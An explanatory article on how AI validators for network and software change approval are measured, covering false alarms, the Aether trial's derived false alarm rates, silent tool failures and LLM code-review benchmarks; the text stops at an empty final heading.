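# Precision and error detection in AI validators for operational change approval

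## How changes are approved and how a validator can be wrong

An AI validator for operational changes automatically checks a planned change to a live system, such as a new router configuration or a software release, before the change takes effect. It is usually built around a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text that can read a request in ordinary English and call other software tools. The validator either passes the change or flags it as possibly faulty, and a flagged change waits for a person to decide what to do with it.

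Operators want such a check because changes cause many outages. Google attributes roughly 70% of the outages in its live systems to changes, a figure cited in *Learning from Change* (Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026), a study of the bank ING. But a validator can pass a change that then breaks something, or hold back a change that would have worked. The first error may cause an outage that everybody notices. The second takes up review time and delays the change, and a validator that treats every doubtful sign as a risk makes this error often.

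### The steps of an approval

Change control is much older than AI. Cisco's *Change Management*, a best-practice guide from 2008, splits an ordinary change into fourteen steps, from planning and testing through authorisation to a review after implementation. The US federal catalogue of security controls, as reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3*, assigns review and approval to bodies such as change advisory boards. These are groups of people, often from several teams, who decide whether a proposed change may go ahead.

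The order of the steps varies between organisations. *Aether* (Auge, Betts and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical sequence for networks, which includes two board reviews. A small change from *Agentic AI and NetDevOps* (Carofiglio, 2025), a talk at a Cisco conference, can be followed through that sequence. A company's customer-records application has to exchange data with a new partner. An engineer opens a ticket asking for three permissions: the partner's address may reach the application's server on port 8443, the server may open connections to the partner, and the server may also reach a new internal analytics module. The ticket describes the intended change but contains no router configuration yet.

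The impact assessment comes next and estimates what the change could affect. Here it lists one device at the edge of the network, border1, whose access control list (the rules for which traffic gets through) will need new entries. It predicts very little downtime and almost no effect on performance.

Then somebody writes the test plan, a list of checks that the change must pass, each with an expected result. For instance, a connection from the partner's address to the server on port 8443 should succeed, and so should one in the other direction. The plan also has to include checks for whatever should stay unchanged, since a new filter rule can open the intended path and block somebody else's. In the process Carofiglio describes, the team also prepares a rollback plan at this stage.

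The advisory board now holds its first review. In the sequence Auge and colleagues describe, it sees the intention, the impact assessment and the test plan, and approves the approach. An engineer then writes the actual configuration, called the change candidate, and tests it against the plan. In Carofiglio's demonstration, the first candidate contained a wrong netmask, the part of a rule that determines how many neighbouring addresses the rule covers. Such a mistake can admit unintended addresses or shut the partner out. The engineer corrected it in a second version.

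After testing, the board meets again to review the results and decide whether to deploy the change. An approved change goes live in a scheduled maintenance window. If it does not behave as expected, the team uses the rollback plan to restore the earlier state. At ING, the team then closes the ticket with a code recording whether the change was successful, successful with problems, failed or cancelled.

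Most of the time needed to get a change approved goes into preparation. Carofiglio says the manual process takes more than three weeks, but the reviews themselves can be brief. *SENTRY* (Arulpragasam, Henrysson and colleagues, 2026) reports that a change request at the Royal Bank of Canada gets about ten minutes of review and goes to about four approvers, who may have to look up dependencies and past incidents in several unconnected tools.

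The person who approves a change should not be the person who requested it. ING follows the four-eye principle, under which at least two independent reviewers must approve each change before deployment. In the European Union, Article 17 of Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 requires financial firms to keep the functions that approve changes independent of those that request and implement them. Firms must also identify fall-back procedures for aborting a change or recovering from one that went wrong.

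### Where the validator enters

An AI validator can do much of the work between the ticket and the second board review. In Aether, a system built by Auge and colleagues, separate LLM agents draft the impact assessment and the test plan. An engineer or another automated system writes the candidate change. Another agent then tests it on a network digital twin, a software model of the live network, where the change can't harm the real one. Aether flags the change if any test fails.

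A person still decides whether to deploy a change. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of LLMs in network and IT operations, distinguishes the authority to propose a change from the authority to execute it, so a system may draft a configuration it has no permission to apply. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in its reference architecture. A validator in this position advises the approver, so the harm its errors do depends on how the approver acts on them, which depends on what the approver sees.

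The approver of a network change typically gets a test report. Carofiglio shows one for a router called core1, which engineers want to empty of traffic before maintenance. The report gives the purpose of the test, the queries the agent ran, the result ("Success") and a short explanation. An approver who knows the router can check the reasoning line by line.

The banks' systems produce a more compact output. Kapel and colleagues designed a score from 0 to 100 for the risk that a change will cause an incident, with a breakdown of the factors that raised or lowered it. SENTRY, the Canadian bank's system, also shows an approver how much each factor added to the predicted risk, for example that the application is one of the bank's "crown jewels". Both banks chose models made of many small decision trees for the verdict, rather than an LLM. Arulpragasam and colleagues explain that these models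 always produce the same score for the same input, so an auditor can reproduce it, while an LLM may answer differently an hour later.

### Four outcomes, four measures

A change is faulty if it would cause harm once deployed and valid if it would not. Since the validator either flags or passes it, there are four possible outcomes. Arulpragasam and colleagues published the counts for 203 changes that they had kept out of SENTRY's training:

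| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes | 22 | 13 | 35 |
| Valid changes | 18 | 150 | 168 |
| Total | 40 | 163 | 203 |

The 13 faulty changes that passed are misses, and the 18 valid changes that SENTRY flagged are false alarms. Four measures follow from the table, differing mainly in their denominators.

- The **detection rate**, also called recall, is the share of faulty changes that the validator flags: 22 of 35, or 63%.
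- **Precision** is the share of flagged changes that are in fact faulty: 22 of 40, or 55%.
- The **false alarm rate** is the share of valid changes that the validator flags: 18 of 168, or 11%.
- The **base rate** is the share of all submitted changes that are faulty: 35 of 203, or 17%.

Precision and the false alarm rate are easy to confuse because both depend on the number of false alarms. Precision is the share of flagged changes that have a real problem, which matters to an approver opening a flagged ticket. Engineers with sound changes care about the false alarm rate, the share of sound changes that are flagged and held up needlessly. In the table, the validator flags about one in nine sound changes, yet nearly half of its flags are false.

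Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor guide here. SENTRY reaches 85% on the 203 changes, but a validator that passed every change would reach 83% and catch none of the bad ones.

Faulty changes are also more common in the table than an approver would see in practice, because the team assembled its data to contain roughly one faulty change for every four valid ones. At ING, Kapel and colleagues could link only 2.4% of 175,000 changes to a serious incident. For a validator of the same quality, precision falls as faults become rarer.

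Measuring a validator's errors also requires deciding which changes were faulty. Arulpragasam and colleagues count a change as faulty if it caused a major incident and put changes associated with minor incidents in the other group, so a few of the 18 false alarms may have flagged real but small problems. Errors are even harder to count outside a test set. A faulty change that passes will often cause visible problems in production, but a valid change that an approver rejects after a flag never goes live, so nobody learns that it would have worked. Measured false alarm rates therefore come from changes whose outcome is already on record, as at the Canadian bank, or from pairs of correct and faulty candidates that experts prepare in advance, as in the tests of Aether.

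### A stricter validator and a better one

Many validators, explicitly or in effect, score each change by how suspicious it looks and flag those above a threshold. Faulty changes tend to score higher than valid ones, but the scores overlap because some faulty changes look routine and some valid ones look alarming. Lowering the threshold makes the validator stricter, so it catches more faulty changes but also flags more valid ones, which raises both the detection rate and the false alarm rate.

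Signal detection theory puts this in numbers. Suppose that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups. Let *d* be the distance between the two averages and *t* the distance of the threshold above the average valid change, both in standard deviations, and let Φ(*x*) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Then

detection rate = Φ(*d* − *t*), and false alarm rate = Φ(−*t*).

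With *d* = 2 and *t* = 1, the validator catches 84% of faulty changes and flags 16% of valid ones. Lowering the threshold *t* to 0.5 raises detection to 93%, but also raises false alarms to 31%. A better validator has a larger *d*. At *d* = 3 and *t* = 1.5, it also catches 93% of faulty changes, but flags only 7% of valid ones. The threshold sets how strict the validator is and is easy to change, whereas increasing *d* requires better evidence or better judgement.

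The area under the ROC curve is a common measure of quality that does not depend on the threshold. The curve plots detection rate against false alarm rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen faulty change looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen valid one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. SENTRY scores 0.87. ING's existing rule-based score reached 0.55 on the bank's own data, which is so close to guesswork that no threshold would make it useful.

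LLMs show the same pattern even where nobody sets a numerical threshold. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave several models short programs, some correct and some with a planted bug, and asked whether each met its written requirement. On one benchmark, MBPP, asking GPT-4o (an OpenAI model from 2024) for reasons made it stricter. When it answered with only yes or no, it accepted 19 buggy programs and rejected 184 correct ones, a false alarm rate of 36%. When the prompt also demanded an explanation, the model accepted no buggy programs, but the false alarm rate rose to 74%. When the prompt demanded a proposed fix as well, the model rejected 451 correct programs, or 88%.

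A validator that raises more false alarms is not necessarily safer. On another benchmark, HumanEval, with the same bare question, GPT-4o caught 98% of the buggy programs and raised false alarms on 26% of the correct ones, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B caught 83% and raised false alarms on 57%. On a third benchmark, QuixBugs, a more demanding prompt that asked Llama for explanations and fixes raised its false alarm rate from 53% to 78%, but Llama caught no additional bugs.

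### What makes a risk ambiguous

Some evidence shows conclusively whether a change is faulty. For example, a filter rule with the wrong netmask is an error regardless of who reviews it. Evidence is ambiguous when it is consistent with both a fault and intended behaviour, or when the information needed to tell them apart is missing.

The report on core1 contains an example of the first kind. The change was meant to leave no traffic on the router, but the agent's initial query found varying levels of it, particularly on one interface. That result was equally consistent with a failed change and with traffic figures recorded before the new configuration took effect. The agent then ran a reachability test, found no flows passing through core1, and reported success. A validator that stopped after the first query and treated its result as a risk would have flagged the change.

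The customer-records change is another example. One of the three permissions in the ticket, the outbound connection to the partner, was already in force. Suppose the engineer therefore leaves it out of the candidate. A validator comparing the ticket with the candidate finds a requested rule missing, and it can only tell whether the omission is deliberate or an oversight by checking the existing configuration. If the digital twin holds no data on that part of the configuration, the test can't determine which it is, but the validator must still pass the change or flag it.

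Ambiguity in this sense depends on the evidence the validator has, so a case may be ambiguous to the validator even when the engineer who wrote the candidate change knows the answer at once. A validator can also raise a false alarm by misreading clear evidence. That error calls for a more capable validator, whereas an ambiguous case calls for more data or a clearer statement of what the change is for.

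### The same words for opposite errors

Anyone who compares published results has to check which class the researchers call "positive". Auge and colleagues treat a faulty change as the positive case, so their false positive is a false alarm, in which Aether blocks a valid change. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), a test of LLMs that assess the quality of written requirements, follows the same convention.

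Jin and Chen do the reverse and treat correct code as the positive case, so rejecting a correct program is a false negative and accepting a buggy one is a false positive. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) also uses "false positive" for a bug that the model failed to catch. So does *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), where the term means that an incorrect program satisfies a specification the model wrote. A low false positive rate in these papers reassures people who fear outages, because it means that few bugs get through. In the other group of papers, it means that few correct changes are rejected, which is good for engineers.

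Precision also depends on which class is treated as positive. Arulpragasam and colleagues report it for both classes, and in the table above it is 55% for flagged changes and 92% for passed ones. Kapel and colleagues use weighted recall, which averages the recall for faulty and valid changes in proportion to their numbers. This equals accuracy, the share of all changes classified correctly, so their best figures of 0.91 and 0.93 are not detection rates. The sections below use the four measures defined with the table, whatever the original papers call them.

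## A measured case: the Aether network change validator

In April 2026 a team from Cisco and the Swiss telecoms company Swisscom published a trial of Aether, the system of LLM agents that drafts a test plan and runs it on a digital twin. Auge and colleagues believe the trial is the first systematic assessment of such agents in network change validation. In the main test, Aether flagged 94% of faulty changes, and 64% of the changes it flagged were faulty. They did not publish a false alarm rate, but those two figures imply that Aether also flagged slightly more than half of the valid changes.

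### Five agents and a digital twin

Aether divides the work among five agents, all running on GPT-4o. An assistant agent talks to the engineer, reads and updates the ticket, and assigns tasks. A query agent answers the other agents' questions about the network, such as which routes a certain router uses. The other three are an impact assessment agent, a test planner and a test executor.

The query agent draws its answers from a map of the network at the centre of the digital twin. The map is a graph that links each device to layers of information about its interfaces, routes and filter rules. The agent has to translate each English question into a database query, often over several attempts. In an example from Carofiglio's talk, it looked for a server's address among the device properties, found no such property, and then searched the interfaces, where the map stores addresses.

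To test a candidate, the executor copies the latest snapshot of the production network, applies the new configuration to the copy and has the twin recompute the routes. It then chooses a tool for each test. Most tests in the catalogue use Batfish, an open-source program that uses configuration files to work out how routers will forward traffic. Batfish can check whether one address can reach another, search for loops, or compare what was reachable before and after the change. Other tools predict delay and packet loss, or look for unusual patterns in the configuration. The twin can't yet run emulated copies of the routers, so the accuracy of its predictions depends on these models.

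Batfish computes its results by fixed rules, but an LLM chooses the queries, fills in the parameters and interprets the results. An agent's mistake in a test can therefore cause a flag even when Batfish works perfectly.

### Eight synthetic scenarios

Auge and colleagues found no public dataset for comparing Aether with other validators, so they built their own. A network expert, with help from generative AI, prepared eight typical changes and wrote one valid and one faulty candidate for each. Three of the changes concern filter rules and backup paths, which are common sources of trouble in real networks. Two others involve routing errors that a general connectivity test can easily miss.

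The team then had an LLM reword each request in three more ways to see whether Aether's answers depended on phrasing. They ran every combination ten times to measure consistency. Four wordings, two candidates and ten repetitions gave 80 runs per scenario.

### Two outages replayed

Auge and colleagues also replayed two past incidents from a large internet provider in a laboratory replica of its network. The replica had only 25 routers, far fewer than the real network, but it had the same architecture and more than 30,000 lines of realistic configuration. Network experts used the incident reviews to decide what a good test plan should have checked.

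One incident was a routing loop in IS-IS, a protocol that routers inside an operator's network use to exchange information about reachable destinations. The provider ran two separate IS-IS domains, and border routers copied routes from each domain into the other, a practice called redistribution. Copying in both directions is risky because a route can leave its home domain through one border router and return through another. Routers can avoid loops if they can distinguish copied routes from originals. The faulty candidate labelled copied routes as internal, so routers could not tell them from the domain's own routes. Routers could then send traffic out of the domain that contained its destination, and the other domain would send it back, so packets looped between the two.

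*Driving autonomous network operations* (Carofiglio, d'Souza and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swisscom outage of this kind. A routine change meant to optimise traffic had passed the tests in Swisscom's physical lab, but those tests had not covered an indirect effect on a dependent service. In production, a missing metric on the redistributed routes caused a forwarding loop that affected customers.

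The other incident was a blackhole, a place where traffic disappears. It involved SRv6, which steers packets through a network using IPv6 addresses. To keep routing tables short, a router can announce one summary route for a block of addresses instead of many specific routes. During a migration, engineers configured an existing summary on a new router, which had routes to different addresses within the block. The core routers now had two apparently equal paths to the whole block and split the traffic between them. Half of the flows went to the new router, which had no route to their destinations and dropped them.

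A general connectivity test would have passed about half the time, depending on which path the test traffic took. Aether's planner used the purpose of the change to write narrower tests, which checked that the routers announced exactly the intended summary route and no longer announced the specific routes it replaced.

*Network Incident Network Analytics Postmortem* (Graf, 2024) shows how long such a fault can go unnoticed. During overnight maintenance at Swisscom in August 2024, engineers changed both the IS-IS structure and the summarisation of SRv6 addresses. Ten internet phone calls dropped, and the part of the mobile network that manages subscribers was interrupted. At 01:51 the engineers reported that they had seen no effect on services. The operations centre confirmed the impact at 11:12, more than nine hours later. A lab reproduction identified an error in the IS-IS redistribution.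 Graf does not mention Aether, but the event closely resembles Aether's two test cases.

### From precision to false alarms

Aether flagged the faulty candidate in every run of both incidents. Its precision was 57% for the IS-IS loop and 90% for the SRv6 blackhole. In the synthetic scenarios, detection was 94% and precision 64%.

These precision figures look better than they are, because half of the candidates in the synthetic tests were faulty. A validator that flagged every change without checking it would catch every fault and still have a precision of 50%. The IS-IS precision is only seven points higher.

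The false alarm rate is more informative, and it takes only a little algebra to recover. Let *D* be the detection rate, *F* the false alarm rate and *P* the precision. With *n* faulty and *n* valid candidates, the validator raises *Dn* correct flags and *Fn* false ones. The *n* cancels out:

*P* = *D* / (*D* + *F*), and therefore *F* = *D*(1 − *P*) / *P*.

For the synthetic tests as a whole, this gives 0.94 × 0.36 / 0.64, or 53%. Applying the formula to each scenario and then averaging gives 56%. The results differ because an average of ratios is not the same as the ratio of the averages.

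| Scenario | Fault in the faulty candidate | Detection rate | Precision | False alarm rate (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Router maintenance | Backup path fails | 60% | 67% | 30% |
| 2. Firewall update | Violates the security policy | 90% | 56% | 71% |
| 3. Filter rule clean-up | New rules not equivalent to the old | 100% | 62% | 61% |
| 4. Packet size settings | Devices don't match | 100% | 62% | 61% |
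| 5. Virtual network migration | Devices not coordinated | 100% | 56% | 79% |
| 6. Provider link migration | Breaks a service guarantee | 100% | 69% | 45% |
| 7. IS-IS redistribution | Routing loop | 100% | 56% | 79% |
| 8. Route summarisation | Blackhole | 100% | 83% | 20% |
| All eight | | 94% | 64% | 53–56% |

If the incident tests also had equal numbers of valid and faulty runs, the same formula gives a false alarm rate of 75% for the IS-IS incident and 11% for the SRv6 incident. If the IS-IS test had two valid runs for every faulty one, its rate would be 38%.

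Each scenario had only one valid candidate, so a rate of 61% means Aether flagged the same valid configuration in 61% of runs and passed it in the rest. The engineer who submitted it would have got a different answer depending on the run or the wording of the ticket.

The rates also vary widely between types of change, and the pattern is similar in the incidents and the synthetic cases. IS-IS redistribution produced many false alarms in both settings (79% and 75%), while route summarisation produced few (20% and 11%). This suggests that the type of change matters more than the size of the network, although two pairs of results are weak evidence.

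An approver would have learned little from a flag in the IS-IS case, because it raised the chance that a candidate was faulty only from 50% to 57%. A pass was far more useful, since no faulty candidate passed. Across the synthetic scenarios, too, a pass lowered the chance of a fault from 50% to about 12%, while a flag raised it only to 64%.

A demonstration can easily hide this weakness. Carofiglio and colleagues follow the Swisscom change through the same kind of system, called the Agentic Network Validator. The validator reports "FAILURE", an engineer corrects the configuration using the test report, and all tests pass on the second run. If the later measurements also apply to that version, it would wrongly flag the corrected configuration in about three out of four such second runs.

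### Faults that passed anyway

Despite this many false alarms, Aether passed the faulty candidate in 40% of runs in the router maintenance scenario. In that scenario, engineers take a router out of service and its traffic should move to a backup path. The backup path has a defect that nobody notices while the main path works.

A plausible reason for the misses is that the most obvious test for this change checks whether the router is empty of traffic, as the test on core1 that Carofiglio showed did. Such a test can pass even if the diverted traffic never arrives, so the plan also needs a test of the backup path. Without one, reading the results more strictly wouldn't help, because they would show no sign of the fault.

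The firewall scenario shows even more clearly that a strict validator can miss errors. Aether flagged the valid candidate in about 71% of runs but passed the faulty one in 10%.

Some of the detections may also have been accidental. Auge and colleagues count a faulty candidate as detected if any test fails, even one unrelated to the fault. In the maintenance scenario, some test failed in about 30% of runs on the valid candidate. If such stray failures were equally common on the faulty candidate and independent of the real fault, tests would catch the fault itself in only about 43% of runs, and stray failures would make up the rest of the 60% detection rate. This calculation is only an illustration. Accidental detections matter because an engineer who receives a flag for the wrong reason may dismiss it and deploy the fault.

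### Main error precision

Auge and colleagues report a second figure, main error precision, that partly addresses this problem. For each scenario, they consider only the test that can catch the main fault, so a flag counts only if that test fails. On this measure, Aether scores 89% in the synthetic scenarios and 100% in both incidents.

The higher score helps to show which tests caused the false alarms. The test for the main fault can't have caught more faulty candidates than all the tests together, so the formula above limits how often valid candidates could have failed it. That limit averages about 13% over the eight scenarios. At least three-quarters of the false alarms must therefore have come from runs in which only other tests failed, as all of them did in the IS-IS incident.

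This is useful to a developer who wants to improve Aether, but an approver can't use it to decide on a change, because knowing which test matters most requires already knowing the fault. The team knew the faults because its expert had planted some and incident reviews had explained the real ones. An approver might see a report in which one of eight tests has failed, with nothing to show whether that test is the important one. If the change is valid, there is no main fault. In the trial, the relevant test for a valid candidate was the one that would have caught the fault in its faulty twin.

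Precision also covers only the cases in which the test failed, so a test can score 100% and still miss some faulty candidates. Auge and colleagues do not report a detection rate for the main test alone. That rate would show how often Aether flagged a faulty change for the right reason.

### Caution, mistakes and overhead

Auge and colleagues attribute the lower precision in the incidents to conservative agents that flag ambiguous behaviour as a risk, and the figures are consistent with a strict validator. In the signal detection model, the synthetic results correspond to a *d* of between 1.4 and 1.5 and a threshold *t* slightly below zero, so the validator flags even an average valid change. SENTRY's results at the Canadian bank correspond to a *d* of about 1.6 and a *t* of about 1.2. The two test sets are too different for these results to rank the systems. But if the model is roughly right,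 SENTRY raises fewer false alarms mainly because it is less strict, which also makes it miss many more faulty changes.

Caution is only part of the explanation. Auge and colleagues also trace most of the precision problems in the incidents to the query agent, which wrote incorrect database queries or misinterpreted the results. Tolerating more ambiguity would not correct these mistakes. In the synthetic scenarios, they point to a third cause, tests that needed data the network map didn't contain or only partly supported.

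They nevertheless consider the overhead acceptable. They cite a "global precision" of 73% for the two incidents, which is about the average of 57% and 90%, and regard Aether as a safety net that catches critical failures other controls miss. Assuming both incidents had the same number of runs, pooling the runs gives a slightly lower precision of 70%.

There is a reasonable case for their view. A run took six to seven minutes in the incidents and less than four on average in the synthetic scenarios, whereas the manual process can take weeks. Aether also produces a detailed report, so an engineer can see which test failed and correct either the change or the test plan. The IS-IS error had gone undetected in a physical lab and caused an outage, and an outage can easily cost more than many needless reviews.

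But the trial measured only the machine's time. It did not record how long an engineer needs to confirm that a flag is false, or how often an approver would believe a false flag and reject a sound change. The trial also used equal numbers of faulty and valid changes. A live queue would have a smaller proportion of faulty changes, so a larger share of the flags would be false. Auge and colleagues list tools for managing false positives as future work.

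### How far the results carry

The synthetic results come from eight valid and eight faulty configurations. The many repeated runs show how consistently Aether judges those configurations, but they don't test other kinds of change. Since the derived false alarm rate ranges from 20% to 79% between scenarios, a different choice of eight could easily have changed the average by ten points or more.

The team that built Aether also designed the test and decided what counted as a correct result. The incidents are a partial check on this, because the faults were real. But there are only two, and both closely resemble synthetic scenarios, so they are weak evidence of how Aether would handle an unfamiliar type of fault. The team plans to release its scenarios and expert answers, which would let others test their own systems on them.

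GPT-4o is also an old model. Microsoft, whose cloud service supplied it for the trial, scheduled all versions of it there for retirement on 1 October 2026 and named GPT-5.1 as the replacement. A newer model might write better database queries and so raise fewer false alarms, though it could not supply data that the network map lacks. Auge and colleagues found that the choice of model matters, since the smaller models they tried first had difficulty using the tools and following the structure of the map.

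No one has published a repeat of the trial with a newer model. Carofiglio and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that the team was working to build the validator's features into Cisco's products. Outshift by Cisco, the company's incubation unit, reported that it and Swisscom were still exploring how to use parts of the system in live operations. In June 2026 Cisco announced a digital twin for validating complex changes before deployment, as part of its Cloud Control product. An "autonomy dial" lets customers review the agents' actions themselves or, once they trust the agents, hand over whole categories of problems. The announcement gives no false alarm rate to help customers decide when to give the agents more autonomy.

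## How ambiguous evidence becomes a flag

Each check in a test plan starts from a requirement, such as "the server can open connections to the partner". The validator gathers evidence about that requirement, interprets it and gives a verdict. An error at any of these steps can cause a valid change to be flagged. The model may add a requirement that nobody stated, a badly written query may return nothing, or the model may misapply a technical rule to good evidence. Prompts can also contribute, because some push the model to look for defects and many require a verdict before the model does any reasoning.

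### An empty query result

In the customer-records change, the engineer left the outbound permission out of the candidate because it was already in force. Suppose the test plan still checks for it. The run below is hypothetical, but Auge and colleagues found errors of this kind in Aether's query agent.

1. Requirement: the edge device border1 must let the server, at address 10.1.4.20, open connections to the partner.
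2. Evidence: the agent searches the network map for filter rules on border1 whose source is 10.1.4.20, and the database returns an empty list. A suitable rule exists, but it covers the block 10.1.4.0/24, a range of 256 addresses that includes the server. The query looks only for an exact match.
3. Interpretation: the agent concludes that no rule permits the connection.
4. Verdict: the check fails, and a single failed check is enough for Aether to flag the change.

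The approver then reads that a required permission is missing. This claim looks convincing because the ticket asks for three permissions and the candidate contains two.

The agent wrongly treated an empty list as proof that the rule doesn't exist. The list would also be empty if the map stored the rule in a place the query didn't search, or if the map held no filter data for border1. Aether's map can represent the same fact in several places, and its query agent often picked one without data and did not try the others.

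An empty result is stronger evidence that a rule is missing when the query is more reliable. If the query always returns nothing when the rule is missing, and returns nothing with probability *r* when the rule exists, then an empty result means the rule is missing with probability 1/(1 + *r*), assuming both cases were equally likely beforehand. That probability is 95% for a query that misses an existing rule 5% of the time, and 67% for one that misses it half the time. The empty result doesn't show how reliable the query is. The agent would have to test the query, for instance by searching in the same way for a rule that is known to exist.

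Bad queries can also hide faults when a test requires something to be absent. In the SRv6 incident, for example, one test checked that routers no longer announced the old specific routes. A malformed query that returned nothing would pass that test even if the routers still announced them. In a test that requires something to be present, the same empty result would cause a false alarm.

A Batfish reachability test would have avoided the problem on border1. Auge and colleagues found that tests using tools like Batfish did much better than direct queries of the map.

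### Firm answers from doubtful results

When a database reports an error, the agent has a reason to try again. Many systems instead return something that looks like a normal answer. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) defines a silent failure as a call that appears to succeed but returns insufficient information without adequately disclosing this.

In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures in commercial data services. One people-search service returned 28,417 records for the job level "vp" and none for "vice_president", with the same success code both times. Language models using services like this for ordinary tasks noticed the silent failure in only 12% of cases, and in 41% they wrongly told the user that no matching records existed. When the service listed its permitted terms in a form that software can check, errors in the choice of term fell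 from 88 of 88 attempts to none of 89. Several of the researchers work for the company whose platform they used, and that company has a commercial interest in well-described services.

Even a warning may not stop an agent from giving a firm answer. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested seven open models on counting records in a catalogue that sometimes ignored part of a query. Without protection, the models gave a wrong count in 74% of the affected runs. With a warning that the result had failed a consistency check, they still did so in 70%. The warning did register, since the models' stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, but they reported a number anyway.

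Wrong answers fell to 18% when the prompt also allowed the reply "cannot be determined", although individual models still ranged from 0% to 59%. Allowing this reply without any warning had almost no effect. The models needed both a sign that the evidence was unreliable and an acceptable way to report it.

A validator whose checks can only pass or fail gives the agent no way to report that it could not confirm something. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents refrain from acting when they should, counts reporting a failed tool and labelling the parts of the result that nobody can verify as correct behaviour. On border1, the agent could have reported that it found no matching rule and could not confirm the permission. The change might still have gone to a person, but the person would have known to check the existing rules rather than look for an error in the candidate.

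### Twelve models review hardware code

The most detailed measurements of how models interpret evidence concern computer code, not network changes. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave 12 models short modules in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits, and asked whether each module met its written specification. The benchmark has 114 pairs, each with a correct and a buggy module for the same specification. Of the bugs, 97 are mistakes LLMs made when trying to write the module, and engineers planted the other 17. Mahmud confirmed every label by simulation.

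The models saw one module at a time and had no tools. The prompt contained everything they needed, so a failed query could not cause a false alarm. The table gives their error rates with the standard prompt, which asked for the verdict first, and with one that asked for the reasoning first.

| Model | Missed bugs, verdict first | False alarm rate, verdict first | Missed bugs, reasoning first | False alarm rate, reasoning first |
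|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (thinking) | 2.6% | 1.8% | 0.9% | 2.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 11.4% | 2.6% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% | 0.0% | 12.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.8% | 14.9% | 1.8% | 17.5% |
| o4-mini | 2.6% | 15.8% | 1.8% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 3.5% | 19.3% |
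| Gemma 4 31B | 3.5% | 38.6% | 3.5% | 15.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 36.0% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.6% | 53.5% | 14.0% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 8.8% | 19.3% |

With the standard prompt, 11 of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, while false alarm rates ranged from 2% to 59%. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 5.5 caught almost the same share of bugs, but GPT-4.1 flagged 67 of the 114 correct modules and Haiku flagged two. Precision was therefore 63% for GPT-4.1 and 98% for Haiku. GPT-4.1's precision and its 98% detection rate are close to Aether's results on the related model GPT-4o (64% precision and 94% detection).

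The standard prompt also allowed models to abstain if the evidence was insufficient. The published error counts show that none did in 2,736 reviews. The evidence was complete, so they had little reason to abstain, but one might have expected models that misjudged half of the correct modules to express some doubt.

### Invented requirements and misapplied rules

Mahmud sorted 86 false alarms from five models by cause. GPT-4.1 mini alone produced 61 of them. The largest group, with 38, consisted mainly of technical errors, such as mistakes about the number of bits in a value. Another 30 concerned timing or reset behaviour, where models often applied requirements that were not in the specification. In 15 cases the model flagged an unusual but legal construct. In the remaining three, its explanation contradicted its verdict.

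In one of the technical errors, Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged a correct multiplier with a stated confidence of 98%. The module shifts a 4-bit number to the left and stores the result in an 8-bit variable. The model flagged the shift as cutting off the upper bits, but in Verilog the width of the destination also determines the width of the calculation, so nothing is lost. The model applied a truncation rule where it did not hold. A network validator could make a similar mistake with Cisco filter rules, which often use an inverted netmask, by reading the inverted mask as an ordinary one.

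Jin and Chen found much the same pattern in ordinary programs. They classified 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting supposedly correct code. Of these, 48% asserted an error in the program's logic, often without an example of an input that would fail. Another 14% cited a requirement that was not in the text, 13% claimed an error at a boundary value, and 12% misread the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Most of the explanations made testable claims about what the program would do.

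In a network review, a model might invent a requirement that every new filter rule log its traffic. Logging may be sensible, but a change that omits it is not faulty unless the operator's policy requires it. Jin and Chen suggest that prompts should distinguish possible risks from confirmed violations, and that a model should cite the exact clause the code allegedly breaks.

### The verdict before the reasoning

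An LLM generates each piece of its answer from the text before it, so if the prompt asks for the verdict first, the explanation that follows can no longer change it. In 15 of Mahmud's reviews, the model worked through the logic after giving its verdict and reached the opposite conclusion. GPT-4.1 mini flagged a correct module and then wrote: "The initial assessment of buggy is incorrect. The code is correct."

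Mahmud's alternative prompt put the reasoning before the verdict and told the model to trace the signals and their timing step by step. All 15 contradictions disappeared, and the weaker models raised far fewer false alarms. Mahmud also tested the two changes separately on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4 31B. Putting the reasoning first raised accuracy by 8 points on average, while the tracing instruction alone, with the verdict still first, lowered it by 1 point. Both changes together raised it by 13 points. Results changed little for models that already reasoned at length.

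For some models, much of this gain came from being less strict. GPT-4.1 mini's false alarm rate fell from 54% to 18%, but the share of bugs it missed rose from 3% to 14%. In the signal detection model, its threshold *t* rose from −0.1 to 0.9, while *d*, which measures how well it separates faulty from valid modules, rose only from 1.9 to 2.0. Gemma 4 31B's *d* rose much more, from 2.1 to 2.8, because its false alarm rate fell from 39% to 16% and it missed no more bugs than before. Anyone who adopts the new order should therefore measure missed faults as well as false alarms.

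Aether is less likely to have this problem. Its agents use ReAct, a method in which the model alternates between reasoning and calling tools before it answers.

### Why asking again did not help

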